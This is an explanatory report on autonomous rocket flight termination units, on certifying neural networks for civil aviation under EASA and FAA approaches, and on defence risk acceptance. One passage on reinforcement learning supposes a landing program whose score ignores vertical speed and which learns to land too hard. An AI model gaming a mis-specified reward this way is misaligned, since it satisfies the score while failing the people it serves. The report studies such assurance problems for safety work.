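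NASA's onboard flight termination unit weighs less than 1.4 kg. It gets the rocket's position from satellite navigation and inertial sensors, so it doesn't need ground radars or a command transmitter. It also works when the rocket is out of sight of any ground station. The launch site can protect several vehicles at once, such as boosters flying back to land.

People still decide whether the range is clear, the weather is acceptable and the unit holds the right rules. After an accident, they warn aircraft and ships about debris. However, nobody has to approve the termination, which removes the delay but also the officer's chance to notice something the rules left out. People therefore have to exercise most of their judgement before launch, when they write the rules.

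### The 2025 deadline

General John Raymond, then head of Air Force Space Command, issued a memorandum on 13 November 2019 requiring rockets launched from the Eastern and Western Ranges to use an autonomous flight termination system by 1 October 2025 (Defense Daily, 2020). The ranges operate from Cape Canaveral in Florida and Vandenberg in California. Raymond wanted to cut costs, make the ranges more resilient and increase the number of launches they could handle. He allowed existing test programmes to keep using ground-commanded destruction until 1 October 2030, after which any programme that still needed it would have to provide that capability itself.

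Launches from the two sites rose from about 10 a year in the mid-2010s to more than 100 a year in the mid-2020s, according to *Enabling Massive Gains in U.S. Launch Frequency* (Schill, 2026). Schill, a Space Force officer and former launch squadron commander, reports that SpaceX first demonstrated its autonomous system on the Falcon 9 in 2017, while United Launch Alliance kept the older equipment into the 2020s and obtained waivers for a few launches after the deadline. The exception for test programmes has also reduced the savings, because the ranges must maintain the old ground equipment for those programmes.

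### Rules, evaluator and wrapper

The Space Force had approved only one autonomous termination system by the time of NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024). Its software has three parts:

- The *Mission Data Load* is a file that holds the rules and boundaries for a flight.
- The *Core Autonomous Safety Software* (CASS) evaluates those rules against the tracking data.
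- The *Wrapper* connects CASS to the unit's sensors and to the ordnance.

Because the rules are separate from the program that evaluates them, engineers can examine CASS thoroughly once and use it on many rockets. Each flight needs a suitable Mission Data Load but not a new program. CASS still has known flaws, and Vandenberg Space Force Base's *Flight Termination System*, an online portal for launch companies, summarizes the capabilities and deficiencies of each release. Even a flawless CASS would make the wrong decision if the Wrapper gave it a wrong position or the Mission Data Load put the destruct line in the wrong place.

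Human officers' rules look varied, but a few basic types cover most of them. An earlier NASA program, which Tech Briefs described in 2010, used four:

- A *threshold rule* applies when a measurement passes a limit, for example when the rocket starts to tumble too fast.
- A *boundary rule* checks whether a point is inside a closed shape on the map. The program counted edge crossings, as in the drone boundary example.
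- A *gate rule* checks whether a point has crossed a line between two fixed or moving points.
- A *green-time rule* limits how long the rocket may fly without valid tracking data.

The green-time rule applies when the unit no longer has valid data on the rocket's position. The program calculates the maximum speed of the predicted impact point from the rocket's last known state and its acceleration. If the point was 30 km inside the destruct line and could move at up to 5 km per second, it could reach the line in six seconds, so the unit must end the flight within that time unless valid data return.

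### From six sensors to one command

A sample boundary rule turns measurements into a command if the predicted impact point is outside the destruct line. Six sensor sources vote on whether it is, and the people who write the rule have to choose how many votes are enough. They could accept one vote, require two, or treat a tie as a violation.

Suppose each source wrongly reports a violation on one flight in 1,000 and misses a real violation one time in 100, and that the sources fail independently. With all six working, the choice has these effects:

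| Votes needed | Healthy rocket destroyed | Real violation missed |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 167 | 1 in a trillion |
| Two | 1 in 67,000 | 1 in 1.7 billion |
| Three (a tie) | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 6.8 million |

Requiring two votes instead of one prevents almost all false terminations and still misses very few real violations. But the numbers in the last column are far too optimistic, because real sources share causes of failure. If several of them use satellite navigation, jamming could affect them all at once.

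If sources drop out and only two remain, any disagreement is a tie, so a rule that terminates the flight on a tie would let a single faulty source destroy the rocket.

The vote then moves the rule through three states: OFF in normal flight, READY when a violation may lead to termination, and ACTIVATE when the unit should end the flight. Two time settings, 0.3 and 0.5 seconds, prevent a momentary glitch from destroying the rocket, but they don't specify how the timers combine. Termination comes 0.8 seconds after the violation begins if the timers run one after the other, or 0.5 seconds after if both start when the violation begins. The settings also don't specify whether the timers restart when the impact point briefly moves back inside the line. If they do, an impact point that keeps crossing the line could delay termination for much longer.

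### What a second is worth

A quick decision matters more when the predicted impact point is moving fast. The point can move much faster than the rocket while the engines are on, but it barely moves when they are off, because the prediction already assumes that the rocket is falling freely.

Suppose a rocket is 50 km up, climbing at 1,000 m/s and moving sideways at 1,000 m/s. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, and the engines stop now, it will hit the ground after:

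(1,000 + √(1,000² + 2 × 9.81 × 50,000)) ÷ 9.81 ≈ 245 seconds

The predicted impact point is therefore about 245 km ahead. If the engines instead add 8 m/s of sideways speed every second, each second of thrust moves the point by:

8 × 245 = 1,960 metres

An impact point moving at roughly 2 km per second travels 6 to 10 km in the 3 to 5 seconds attributed to the human officer, and 1 to 1.6 km in the sample rule's delay of 0.5 to 0.8 seconds. The gap widens later in the flight, when the impact point moves faster because the rocket would take longer to fall and is often accelerating harder. At 10 km per second, the impact point would travel 30 to 50 km during the officer's delay.

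A quicker decision lets safety staff put the destruct line closer to the area it protects, so a healthy rocket that drifts slightly off course has more room before the onboard unit destroys it. NASA counts these wider limits among the unit's advantages. The distance between the line and the protected area must also cover the time between the destruct command and the end of powered flight, which can be much longer than the timers, as it was on the Starship flight of April 2023.

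### Validating the rules

A flight needs approval for its termination hardware, its software and its particular file of rules. The main American standard is the Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), known as RCC 319. It includes provisions on waivers, older systems and acceptance at any of the major US test ranges. At Vandenberg, launch companies must also meet SSCMAN 91-710, the Space Force's manual of range safety requirements, and RCC 324, which covers tracking sources.

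The company and the safety office *tailor* these documents to each programme by agreeing which requirements apply, which to change and what to add. Vandenberg Space Force Base warns companies that its portal is not a checklist and that following it doesn't excuse them from the tailored requirements.

The FAA (2025) has an advisory circular on flight safety systems for commercial launches. Like the agency's guidance for aircraft, the circular is optional. The first edition covers only single-use systems.

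The Mission Data Load has a validation campaign of its own, which moves from simulation towards the finished rocket:

1. **Drafts.** The launch company turns the planned trajectory and the safety limits into draft rules, and people review and correct them before testing begins.
2. **Monte Carlo trajectories.** Engineers simulate many flights with random differences in conditions such as wind and thrust. The rules should leave every acceptable flight alone and end the dangerous ones in time.
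3. **Software in the loop.** The flight software runs with the actual rule file on simulated sensor data. This can reveal a rule that looks right on paper but that CASS interprets differently.
4. **Hardware in the loop.** Engineers repeat the tests on the flight type of unit, with realistic electrical signals. Errors in timing or in the sensor connections may appear only here.
5. **End-to-end test.** The installed system has to carry a termination command all the way from its inputs to the ordnance circuit, with the charges safely isolated.

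The file on the rocket must then be *bit-identical* to the one that passed, with every 0 and 1 the same. Engineers confirm this with a *checksum*, a short number calculated from the whole file. A randomly altered file has about one chance in 4.3 billion of producing the same 32-bit checksum.

The checksum cannot detect an error that was already in the approved file. For example, typing a longitude near Cape Canaveral as 80.3 degrees west instead of 80.4 would move one corner of the destruct line almost 10 km out to sea. If this takes the corner further from the planned trajectory, every simulated healthy flight will still pass, and the approved and loaded files will match. Only a simulated failure near that corner, or a careful reviewer, would reveal the error. The choice of simulated failures therefore matters more than the total number of simulations.

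Flight experience is only a limited test of the unit. By mid-2019, according to NASA, it had flown on four Rocket Lab Electron launches and one UP Aerospace launch in *shadow mode*, in which it evaluates the rules but can't end the flight. Such flights test the sensors under real vibration and can expose false terminations, but they don't show how the unit would respond to a rocket that was out of control.

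NASA also requires the unit to be 99.9% reliable with 95% confidence. Engineers would need 2,995 successes in a row to show this through independent trials alone. Simulations can supply that many runs, but they all depend on the same model of how the rocket behaves when something breaks.

### Why rockets carry two units

With a single flight termination unit, designers would have to choose what happens when it loses power. If the unit did nothing, the rocket would fly on with no protection for the people below, but if it destroyed the rocket, one loose connector could end an otherwise normal flight.

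*European Autonomous Flight Termination Systems Based in Smart Avionics* (Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2024) describes SAFEST, a European flight termination unit under development at the Spanish company SENER. Two units work as a pair and constantly exchange information about their condition. Each has its own satellite receiver, inertial sensors and backup batteries, plus a fail-safe circuit that ends the flight if the unit's power fails. The circuit does not act as long as the other unit reports that its own fail-safe is working. The rocket therefore keeps flying under the other unit's protection if one unit loses power, and the flight ends if both do.

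Similarly, a unit that loses all its valid position data doesn't start the green-time countdown if the other unit is still healthy.

SAFEST is more independent than the parachute system on the Zurich drone, which relied on the flight controller to decide when to fire. It can also accept data from the rocket's own navigation system, so designers have to make sure that faulty navigation data cannot outvote the separate sensors. Two units offer much less protection against a bad rule, because if both hold the same incorrect destruct line, they will err in the same way at the same moment.

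The launch crew also needs protection from the units. Before launch, the operator enables the rules with the termination output unpowered, and checks that the tracking data are valid and that no rule would trigger termination. The operator switches on the master arm only after these checks. The charges also have a safe-and-arm device.

Ramírez and colleagues recommend blocking termination for a short time after lift-off, or below a set height, so that the unit doesn't blow up the rocket beside the launch pad. Another condition permanently disables termination once the unit's responsibility for the flight has ended. After that, neither a broken rule nor a power failure will trigger it.

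### Which way to fail

Even with a backup unit, designers must decide how the system should respond to an unrecoverable fault. An artillery fuze should fail without exploding, because its own crew may be standing next to it. But a termination unit that fails silently on an uncrewed rocket in flight may leave thousands of people exposed.

Termination systems on uncrewed rockets are generally designed to favour destroying the rocket if the system itself becomes faulty, because this protects the public at the expense of only the rocket and its payload. According to NASA, this preference applies throughout the design, down to individual units of software, and many unrecoverable errors in the termination system will destroy the rocket even if nothing else fails.

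If a flight termination system destroys a rocket because of a fault in the system itself, it could kill the crew of a healthy rocket. NASA therefore requires termination systems on crewed rockets to tolerate any single fault without destroying the vehicle. The system must still protect the public, so it can't do nothing whenever something breaks.

It is hard to satisfy both requirements at once with duplicate hardware. For example, suppose each unit independently fails to act on one dangerous flight in 1,000 and wrongly orders destruction on one healthy flight in 1,000.

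| Arrangement | Dangerous rocket flies on | Healthy rocket destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| One unit | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two units, either can fire | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Two units, both must agree | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Three units, any two must agree | 1 in 333,000 | 1 in 333,000 |

Letting either of two units trigger destruction suits an uncrewed rocket, because it protects the public very well and the only drawback is occasionally losing a vehicle unnecessarily. Requiring both units to agree protects a crew but leaves the public less safe than a single unit would. Three units that vote protect both the public and the crew better than a single unit, but they require more equipment and a voting circuit that must not itself become a single point of failure. None of these arrangements helps if the units share a software error that orders destruction, which is a serious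 problem when a crewed rocket reuses code deliberately written to favour destruction.

Crewed flights also need time for escape. After the rocket breaks a rule, the system may have to warn the crew, let the capsule separate and wait until it is far enough away before firing the charges. At an impact-point speed of 2 km per second, a two-second wait would use another 4 km of margin. Shutting down the engines first would avoid most of that loss, because the impact point nearly stops moving when thrust ends, but a damaged rocket may not respond to the shutdown command.

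NASA also asks designers to consider whether the crew or controllers should be able to see what the system is about to do, command it or override it. An override could save a crew from a false alarm, but it could also bring back the hesitation that the onboard unit was meant to eliminate, when people on the ground might be in danger. NASA certifies each crewed flight under its standards for carrying people, and the flight must also meet the Space Force's requirements for protecting the public.

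### Work in Europe

Europe started later. In October 2024, Ramírez and colleagues wrote that no rocket had yet launched from European soil with an autonomous termination unit, and that Europe had no clear standard for designing or operating one. SAFEST, which has European Union funding, is still a demonstrator. Its developers want it to work alongside traditional termination systems, because a new unit would need its own flight campaigns before anyone could rely on it. Ramírez and colleagues knew of one other European project, Kassav-2, led by the French space agency CNES, but it did not appear to be continuing.

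Each European country has its own flight safety rules, so the developers propose a unit that each launch site can adapt. A range safety officer could change the settings or install separate termination code, including code that export controls prevent the officer from sharing with the manufacturer. This would make one unit usable in many countries, but it gives up part of the advantage of CASS, where only the rule file changes, not the program that evaluates it. A safety office that installs its own code must validate that code as well as the boundaries, and the manufacturer may be unable to help if it can't see the code.

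Approval also depends on the launch site. The Swedish Space Corporation's *Esrange FTS Range Approval Process* sets out separate procedures for approval, tailoring and waivers at its Esrange launch site. Without a common European standard, a company that launches the same rocket from two countries may need two safety offices to approve the same termination unit.

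## Certifying learned components in civil aviation

Nobody can read a neural network's weights the way a range safety officer can read each rule in a rocket's termination unit and ask why it is there. A company that wants to put a network in a civil aircraft therefore has to offer other evidence. European and US regulators agree that DO-178C alone doesn't supply this evidence, but they emphasise different ways of providing it.

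The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the joint SAE–EUROCAE committee get much of their confidence from controlling how developers build a learned component. These bodies want to know which data the developers collected, how they trained the network and how they checked each step. The FAA puts more weight on measuring the finished model. Bezzecchi and colleagues call the European approach top-down, because general guidance comes before the first approvals, and the American one bottom-up, because the FAA works out its requirements on real projects.

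The case for controlling the process is that a measured error rate is only as reliable as the test images. If a team forgot to photograph runways in haze, its test results will look excellent but won't measure how the network performs in haze. The case for measuring the product is that a team can follow the same procedure twice, with different random starting weights, and get two networks that behave differently, only one of which will fly on the aircraft.

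### Stating the conditions and collecting the data

EASA's central idea is *learning assurance*, which extends development assurance to cover errors in the learning process. The finished component must also perform at a stated level, cope with inputs it has not seen before and tolerate small disturbances. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, dated March 2024, includes a partial worked example based on a visual landing system from Daedalean. The runway detector below is a simpler, invented example that shows what each step involves.

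Suppose a company wants a network to mark the four corners of a runway in a camera image, so that a cockpit display can outline the runway for the pilot. The developers begin with the operational design domain:

| Condition | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Distance from the runway | 500 m to 4 km |
| Sun | At least 5 degrees above the horizon |
| Visibility | At least 5 km |
| Runway | Paved, 800 to 3,000 m long, no snow |
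| Sideways offset from the centreline | Up to 200 m |

The table leaves out runway width. If the camera has a 60-degree field of view spanning 2,000 pixels, a runway 45 metres wide covers about 21 pixels at 4 km, while one 18 metres wide covers only 9. A network trained on large airports could miss the narrower runway even when the flight meets every condition in the table.

EASA asks for two descriptions, partly to catch omissions like this. The operational domain covers the whole system and might give visibility in kilometres, while the operational design domain covers the learned component in finer detail and might set a minimum width in pixels. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), which includes work from the German Aerospace Center, says developers get no further guidance on how to define either one, and proposes a standard table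 format and a process for filling it in.

Next come the data requirements. The developers might divide the conditions into five bands of distance, four sun positions, three bands of visibility, three types of surface and four bands of sideways offset:

5 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 720 combinations

A collection of 100,000 images would average 139 for each combination. But pilots mostly land at large airports in good weather, so some combinations might have no images. A written requirement for at least 50 images for each combination would expose the gaps. The developers also need rules for labels. For example, two people could independently mark the corners of every runway, and a third could settle any disagreement of more than two pixels.

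The developers then divide the images into three sets. They use the *training set* to adjust the network's weights, and the *validation set* to compare versions of the network and decide when to stop training. (This machine-learning term has little to do with validating requirements.) They hold back the *test set* to measure the finished network.

Developers should keep all the images from each flight together when they divide the data into training and test sets. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces near-duplicates, so a random split would put a near-duplicate of almost every test image in the training set, and the network could score well by memorising it. If the detector has to work at unfamiliar airports, developers should also keep all images of the test runways out of the training set.

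During training, a program repeatedly compares the corners the network predicts with the labels and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The developers record the data, software and settings behind each version so that an auditor can trace the final network to the run that produced it. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that EASA prefers to rely as little as possible on the training tools and to concentrate on the finished, frozen model. Developers have to qualify those tools only if they want certification credit for them.

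### Images the network has not seen

The developers now need to show that good results in testing will carry over to new flights. EASA asks for a *generalisation bound*, an upper limit on the network's error on new data. One standard formula is:

true error ≤ measured error + √( (ln M + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2n )

Here *n* is the number of independent images, δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong, and *M* is the number of different networks that the developers could have chosen using those images. An "error" has to be a yes-or-no event, such as a corner more than three pixels out of place.

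For the test set, M is 1, because the network was finished before anyone used those images. With 10,000 images and δ at 5%, the square root is 1.2 percentage points. If the network misplaces a corner in 0.5% of the test images, the developers can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 1.7%.

The same formula is useless for the training set, because training could have picked any possible version of the network, and a network with a million 32-bit weights has 2³²˒⁰⁰⁰˒⁰⁰⁰ of them. With 100,000 training images, the margin is about 1,050 percentage points, even though an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 111 billion images. Mathematicians have tighter formulas, but in practice much of the evidence comes from the test set.

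The test set therefore needs protection. If the developers try 20 networks on it and keep the best one, M becomes 20 and the margin grows from 1.2 to 1.7 points. If they change the training in response to the failures they see, the formula no longer applies and they need new test images.

The images also have to be independent. Ten thousand consecutive frames are less than six minutes of video. If the test images came from 50 approaches, and all the images from one approach tended to succeed or fail together, the effective sample size would be closer to 50 and the margin would be about 17 points. The bound also assumes that the test images reflect the mix of conditions in service, so it doesn't account for an airline that flies into more haze than the developers expected.

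EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* announces the final report of MLEAP, a research project that looked for practical ways to meet these objectives. The project investigated how to show that data are representative, how to guarantee generalisation, and how to assess robustness.

For the runway detector, a *robustness* test could add blur, glare or simulated raindrops to test images and record how strong each effect must be before a detected corner moves by three pixels. Proofs can extend this to every small change to a given image's pixels. The developers also need to know what happens outside the permitted conditions. Even if the detector works well in daylight, the display might draw a confident outline around a motorway in the snow.

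EASA also wants *explainability*, meaning understandable and relevant information about how the component produced its results. Engineers might use a heat map that shows which pixels influenced the answer most. A pilot on final approach needs something simpler, such as an outline that disappears when the system can't find the runway reliably. Where developers cannot fully explain a network's internal logic, EASA expects extra safety measures. It wants systems to record data for monitoring in service and for accident investigations.

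### From the workstation to the aircraft

Developers usually train a network on powerful computers, then convert it to run on smaller ones. For example, they might replace each 32-bit weight with an 8-bit number, which has only 256 possible values. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, the values are about 0.0078 apart, so rounding changes a weight by up to 0.0039.

A rounding error of up to 0.0039 is tiny for one weight, but a unit in the network may add up 1,000 weighted inputs. If every input is 1 and every weight is off by the full 0.0039 in the same direction, the total changes by 3.9. Errors in random directions mostly cancel, and the total then typically changes by about 0.07. The developers can't assume the errors will always cancel enough, so they run the same test images through both versions of the network and compare the corners.

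EASA requires developers to document each conversion and show that it has not degraded the network's behaviour. If they later change the onboard computer, they must work out which evidence they need to produce again. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that the comparison has to include the integrated system, because an error may appear only when the software and the chip work together.

### The W-shaped process

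Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from general requirements to detailed design, and up the right side from testing small parts to testing the whole system. For learned components, EASA and the committee add another V for the data and the model, which makes a W:

1. **Down.** Developers write requirements for the runway detector and define its conditions and data.
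2. **Up.** They collect the images, train the network and verify the trained model.
3. **Down.** They convert the model into software or hardware for the aircraft.
4. **Up.** They check that the onboard version still behaves like the trained one, then test it in the complete system.

Testing the trained model at the middle of the W helps engineers locate faults. If the trained model passes its tests but the onboard version fails, they can examine the conversion instead of repeating months of data collection.

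To fit this into existing practice, the committee treats the learned part as a *machine learning constituent*. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the committee's draft standard, defines this as one or more models together with the data processing they need to run. Developers assure the constituent as a single unit. For the runway detector, it would include the code that shrinks and sharpens the image before it reaches the network. If that code swapped the red and blue channels, the detector could fail even if every weight were correct.

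A constituent may contain several pieces of software and hardware, or it may be one part of a larger program. ARP4754B, DO-178C and DO-254 still apply in either case.

### What the draft standard covers

The committee's draft, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is meant to turn this process into a standard that regulators in both places can accept. Existing guidelines gave the committee only a partial basis for this work. In *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval*, Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues (2022) compared those guidelines with the committee's list of learning-assurance objectives and found that only three covered more than half of it.

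The first edition covers only supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer, and the training must happen offline. The weights must stay fixed in service, because a network that kept learning would gradually turn into one that nobody had tested, and each aircraft in a fleet might end up with a different version. The draft covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic control equipment, but not information security or human factors.

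The standard's most important limit is on the consequences of failure. Developers first assess the hazard in the usual way, and they cannot use the standard if the component needs a level stricter than DAL C. If a pilot can see the real runway and uses the detector's outline only as an aid, a misplaced outline might reduce safety margins without causing a crash, which could put the detector at level C. If the same network steered an airliner to the ground with nobody checking, an error could kill everyone on board, so the detector would be at level A.

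According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee has not agreed on initial guidance for levels A and B. EASA also plans to exclude these levels at first. The first edition could therefore help with advisory systems but not with a learned system that replaces the human pilot.

Publication of ED-324 has also slipped. The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments for the committee to address. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The worked examples have moved from the second quarter of 2026 to June 2027, so early users may have to apply the standard for six months without them.

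### EASA's levels and rules

The delay affects EASA too, because the agency is writing its own rules and wants the standard to support them. Those rules depend partly on how much of the work people hand over to the AI. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, describes four levels. The examples in this table apply them to runway images:

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
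|---|---|---|
| 0 | Processes information without direct contact with the user or any link to a decision | Sorts stored runway images in the background |
| 1 | Assists a person who makes the decisions | Outlines the runway or suggests abandoning the landing |
| 2 | Takes decisions or actions under human oversight | Steers the approach while the pilot can override it |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Lands with nobody on board |

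These levels describe how work is divided between the AI and people, so they are separate from development assurance levels. A Level 1 display could contribute to a fatal crash if pilots trusted it in poor visibility, while a Level 3 drone weighing a few hundred grams might be unable to hurt anyone seriously.

Pilots' representatives are wary of the higher levels. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the European Cockpit Association, which wants humans to remain the sole decision-makers and warns against rules that could be read as giving AI operational authority. EASA accepts that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. The person needs a workable role, with training, alerts and a realistic chance to take over.

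EASA has published a series of concept papers, which are guidance, not law. It already applies them to individual projects through *special conditions*, extra requirements for features that the normal rules don't cover. The formal rules will have to reflect the European Union's AI Act, whose Article 108 connects it to aviation law.

On 10 November 2025 EASA published the first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The agency describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that should eventually work across aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that it covers assurance, human factors and ethics for data-driven systems and is meant to encourage controlled experiments in lower-risk areas.

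The general framework still has to be adapted to the rules for particular fields, such as aircraft design, and EASA's plan makes this a separate task. The agency promised a second notice for 2026 but had not published it by 10 September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). EASA had also not yet responded to the comments on the first notice.

The expected date of the first approval has also slipped. In October 2024, Guillaume Soudain, EASA's AI programme manager, said that the agency's framework would allow it to certify a Level 1 system in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* later cited Soudain as saying that a traffic detection system might be certified early in 2026. The AI work that EASA described to the Asia-Pacific authorities in September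 2026 consisted of guidance, proposed rules and research, with no approved product.

Le Journal de l'Aviation (2026), in *Le système ROAAS d'Embraer certifié…*, reports that Embraer's runway overrun warning system gained European certification in July. This approval is not evidence that EASA has certified a learned component, because engineers can build such a system with ordinary calculations of speed, height and stopping distance. It could be mistaken for such evidence because *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* (Dubois, undated) suggested that runway overrun warnings might be the first use of AI to win approval.

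### Reinforcement learning and Level 3

Issue 02 covered only Levels 1 and 2. On 3 June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 for comment until 12 August. EASA (2026) says the new issue adds Level 3 and extends the guidance to *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and learns from a score, and to AI that reasons from explicitly stated knowledge.

Learning assurance is harder to apply to reinforcement learning than to the runway detector, because there is no set of images with correct answers. A program that learns to land in a simulator creates its own data by trying actions, so the situations it practises depend on what it has learned so far. Developers have to ask whether the simulator covers enough kinds of wind, runway and equipment failure, and whether the program encountered them in training.

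The score needs checking as carefully as a written requirement. If it rewards touching down close to the centreline but ignores vertical speed, the program may learn to land in the right place but too hard. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the opening chapters of the 239-page paper, says assurance will check whether training scenarios are correct, complete and representative, much as it does for ordinary data. The SAE–EUROCAE committee is further behind and does not plan to finish its report on the gaps in ED-324 for reinforcement learning until June 2027.

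For Level 3, the same post describes *remote oversight*, in which a person steps in when the system raises an alert, and *delegated oversight*, in which a separate system takes over the monitoring. The separate system would resemble a runtime monitor, and would have the same weakness if it got its information from the component it was monitoring.

The most debatable proposal concerns *net safety benefit*. Certification is traditionally based on the consequences of a system's failure, with no credit for accidents the system prevents. Under the proposal, a system that makes operations safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower than usual. The level could not fall below a set minimum, the reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures, and an EASA board would have to approve it.

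There is a good argument for certifying some learned components less strictly. Suppose a runway detector would prevent ten landings on the wrong runway for every one it caused. If the cost of meeting assurance level C kept it out of small aircraft, strict certification would lead to more accidents. But someone has to establish the ten-to-one ratio before the system is in general use, which is difficult. EASA's proposal allows *shadow operations*, in which a system runs during real flights to gather data. These could show how often the detector disagreed with the pilot, but not how pilots would behave once they relied on it.

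### What the FAA wants to measure

The FAA has moved more slowly towards general rules. It held technical meetings with industry in 2022 and 2023, then published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. Under the roadmap, companies should use existing safety processes unless these are clearly inadequate. The FAA will start with less critical functions and with models that do not change after deployment. It sees experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights as good ways to gain experience. It also warns against treating AI as a person, because the people who design and develop a system must stay accountable for it.

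The FAA has used its meetings with industry to describe six characteristics of a trained model, which Bezzecchi and colleagues list. For the runway detector, they might lead to requirements like these:

| Characteristic | Possible requirement |
|---|---|
| Precision | Corners lie within one pixel of the labels on average |
| Behaviour | The display outlines runways in the permitted conditions and shows nothing in snow |
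| Expected error | A corner is more than three pixels out in at most 1.7% of new images |
| Level of confidence | The evidence supports that error rate with 95% confidence |
| Sensitivity | Darkening an image by 5% moves no corner by more than half a pixel |
| Data completeness | Every combination of conditions has at least 50 images |

The FAA expects applicants to set requirements of this kind for each system and then show that the deployed system meets them. The limits will depend on the function. An error of half a pixel might be fine for an outline on a display but too much for a system that controls the landing.

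### The Collins cruise adviser

The clearest American test case is a function from Collins Aerospace called Recommended Cruise Level, which suggests a good altitude to the pilot. A conventional algorithm can calculate this altitude but needs a lot of computing, so Collins used a small neural network. The function is at design assurance level (DAL) D because the pilot decides whether to follow its recommendations.

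Collins gave the FAA a white paper with three kinds of evidence:

- a description of the network, its purpose and its operational design domain
- an account of the data, where they came from and how Collins trained the network
- test results that showed the model met its requirements for accuracy and reliability

The two sides then agreed on an *issue paper*, a document the FAA uses to settle questions that existing guidance does not cover. It sets out how this evidence can satisfy the airworthiness requirements and applies to several of the FAA's technical standard orders, which are minimum standards for particular types of equipment. The paper establishes what Collins has to show, but it does not certify the finished product.

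Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom (Darren Cofer) works for Collins, conclude that companies can certify new kinds of machine learning under existing processes if they supply good enough evidence. The case supports this for simple advisory functions, but Collins already had a conventional algorithm that gave acceptable answers. Engineers can use such an algorithm to label as many examples as they like and to check the network anywhere in its range. Most developers of vision systems can't do this, because they have no formula for tasks such as locating a runway in a photograph.

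Another drawback of the case-by-case approach is that an agreement with one company helps others only if they can find out what it contains. Bezzecchi and colleagues want both regulators to publish more detailed papers for common uses, so that applicants don't each have to discover the requirements by negotiation.

### Process or product

The FAA objects that the ED-324 draft focuses too heavily on how developers work and not enough on the model they install. The committee's presentation at an FAA meeting in August 2025 contains a partial reply. SAE International and EUROCAE call the draft performance-based because safety in machine learning depends on meeting performance thresholds and limiting errors. They also say that a deployed model is software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified.

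This answers a crude version of the objection, that a company could get a bad network approved by producing good paperwork. It doesn't settle how much of the evidence should come from tests of the installed version. A company could verify its trained model thoroughly and then only briefly compare it with the converted version, and the 8-bit example shows why the FAA would object.

The FAA still needs control over the development process. Suppose a company buys a network with no record of its training, and the network finds the runway in 99.9% of the test images. That result could be misleading, because the supplier may have trained the network on the same images. Without records, the company can rule this out only by collecting new images that the supplier could not have seen. It would also have to show that the new collection was complete, since completeness is one of the characteristics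 the FAA itself lists.

EASA's approach also includes a lot of measurement, since developers must report performance on independent data and set a generalisation bound. In practice, then, the regulators disagree about how much weight to give measurement. This could still be expensive, because a company may have to certify the same component twice if the regulators ask for different evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues suggest joint pilot projects and more use of the existing agreement under which the FAA and EASA recognise each other's findings. They also want both regulators to endorse ED-324 once it is published, as they did with DO-178C.

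### Automation without learning

Some companies avoid these questions by leaving machine learning out. The FAA first certified Garmin's Autoland in 2020, on the Piper M600, a small turboprop. If the pilot becomes incapacitated, Autoland can take over, choose an airport, fly there, tell air traffic control what it is doing and land. Its developers used conventional software, so they could trace its behaviour to written requirements in the usual way.

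Autoland uses runway coordinates from a database and satellite navigation to locate the aircraft, so it doesn't have to find the runway in a camera image. It can't use the same information to detect a lorry that has broken down on the runway. A learned component is easiest to justify for tasks like spotting that lorry, or a light aircraft that isn't transmitting its position, because no database records these hazards.

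## Defence practice: risk acceptance, testing and command responsibility

Defence ministries analyse and test a weapon, reduce the risk where they can, and have a named official accept the rest. They accept some risk because weapons are hazardous by design, so engineering cannot make them harmless, and because going without a new weapon can also get people killed. A civil regulator, by contrast, can refuse to approve a neural network until somebody works out how to assure it, and airlines lose little by waiting.

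Suppose a company offers an automatic gun that protects an airbase by detecting drones and shooting them down. Without the gun, drone attacks would kill an expected four people a year, and the gun would prevent three of those deaths. Engineers estimate that the gun has a 1 in 200 chance each year of shooting down a friendly helicopter with six people aboard, which is 0.03 expected deaths a year. On these figures, refusing the gun would lead to 100 times as many expected deaths as it would prevent.

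The calculation depends on two estimates of very different quality. The rate of drone attacks comes from monthly counts at the base, but nobody has seen the gun hit a helicopter, so the risk of that has to be estimated from analysis and tests. The calculation also counts all deaths equally, even though the gun protects the troops it puts at risk but not the families living under its line of fire.

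### Who signs for the risk

The American method comes from MIL-STD-882E, the standard that ranks interlocks above warnings and training. Its text, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), has engineers grade each hazard by severity and probability. A catastrophic mishap causes at least one death, a permanent total disability, irreversible environmental damage or a loss of $10 million. A critical one might put three people in hospital or cost $1 million. The two grades together give a risk level:

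| Probability over the life of one item | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
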